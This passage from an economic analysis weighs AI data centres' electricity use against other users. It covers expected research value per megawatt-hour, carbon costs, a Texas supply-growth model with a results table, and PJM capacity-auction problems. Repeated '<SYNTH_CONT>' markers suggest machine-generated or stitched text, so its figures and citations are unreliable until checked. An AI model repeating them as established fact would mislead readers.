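Even the larger figure is little help in deciding where the next megawatt-hour should go, because most of the surplus comes from the most valuable uses, which already have their power. It is more useful when labs are so short of compute that they limit use instead of raising prices, because some very valuable uses may then lack compute.

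Scientific results are different, since even the last experiment may lead to a discovery that helps everyone. Suppose a company's research project uses 10,000 megawatt-hours and has a 1 per cent chance of finding a treatment worth $10 billion to patients. The expected benefit is $10,000 per megawatt-hour. If the company can capture a tenth of that benefit, the project is worth $1,000 per megawatt-hour to the company, and a top AI lab that wanted the power for its chatbot could outbid it. With a chance of one in 10,000, however, the expected benefit is only $100 per megawatt-hour, less than the same electricity is worth to the owner of the electric car.

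Nobody knows these odds for AI research as a whole. Labs give away useful results, such as the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the dollar value of that proof is unknown. A lab's compute also serves many customers who aren't doing research, so the value of a discovery can't justify all of the lab's electricity.

Revenue can also overstate the benefit to society. When a trading firm uses AI to make money, part of its gain is another trader's loss. A company that uses AI to win customers from a rival with equally good products may spend a lot on tokens but benefit society very little. AI can do direct harm too, for example by making fraud cheaper.

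If carbon damage is valued at $51 per ton, the unsold benefits would have to average about $50 per megawatt-hour to outweigh it. That is about 2 per cent of what Anthropic earns per megawatt-hour across all its compute, so it seems easy for useful work to achieve. It would be much harder for the cheapest uses, which earn little more than the cost of their power.

### When both can grow

Society may not have to choose between AI and other uses if it can build enough power stations for both. Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, model this for Texas. At the starting price of $30 per megawatt-hour, data centres use 8 GW and everyone else uses 55 GW. If the price stayed at $30, data centres' demand would grow by 6 GW a year and other demand by 3 per cent. Other users stop buying altogether if the average price reaches $70, while data centres hold out until $150. Their formulas give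 these results after six years:

| New supply per year | Price per MWh | Other users | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 33 GW | 30 GW |
| 3 GW | $42 | 46 GW | 35 GW |
| 6 GW | $35 | 58 GW | 41 GW |
| 9 GW | $27 | 71 GW | 46 GW |

With no new supply, data centres nearly quadruple their use and everyone else has to cut theirs by about 40 per cent. If supply grows by 6 GW a year, both groups use more than at the start, although the price still rises. Keeping the price at $30 would take about 7.8 GW of new supply a year.

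Other users probably cut back more in the model than they would in reality. At $30, a 1 per cent rise in price reduces their demand by 0.75 per cent, whereas Watten and colleagues cite short-run estimates of about 0.1 per cent. Real households would maintain most of their electricity use and pay much higher bills, at least for the first few years.

Crosier and colleagues explain why high prices may not attract enough investment in new power stations. Suppose a company owns 10 GW of plants that sell power at $30 per megawatt-hour, and adding one more gigawatt would lower the price to $28. The new plant would bring in $28,000 an hour, but revenue from the old ones would fall by $20,000 an hour. The company would therefore build the plant only if its power cost less than $8 per megawatt-hour. A newcomer has no existing revenue to lose, so it would build at any cost below $28. The problem is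 therefore worst where a few companies own most of the supply and new ones struggle to get a grid connection.

Investors also worry that the data centres won't come. In Rogelberg (2026), *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper*, Watten warns that if the grid is expanded for demand that never appears, the fixed costs will fall on fewer customers. Bills can therefore rise when there is too much capacity as well as when there is too little.

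High prices have failed to bring enough new supply to PJM. Its July auction attracted only 525 MW of new capacity, less than a tenth of the shortfall. Without the cap, the price would have been $555 per megawatt per day instead of $325, according to PJM's simulation. That might have attracted more investment. But Crosier and colleagues put the wait for a gas turbine at five to seven years, so customers would have paid existing plants the higher price for years before any new ones opened.

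A data centre can avoid some of these problems by building its own power station, as long as the station adds to the total supply. If the developer outbids a utility for a turbine, the data centre opens sooner but the utility's customers wait longer for new power.
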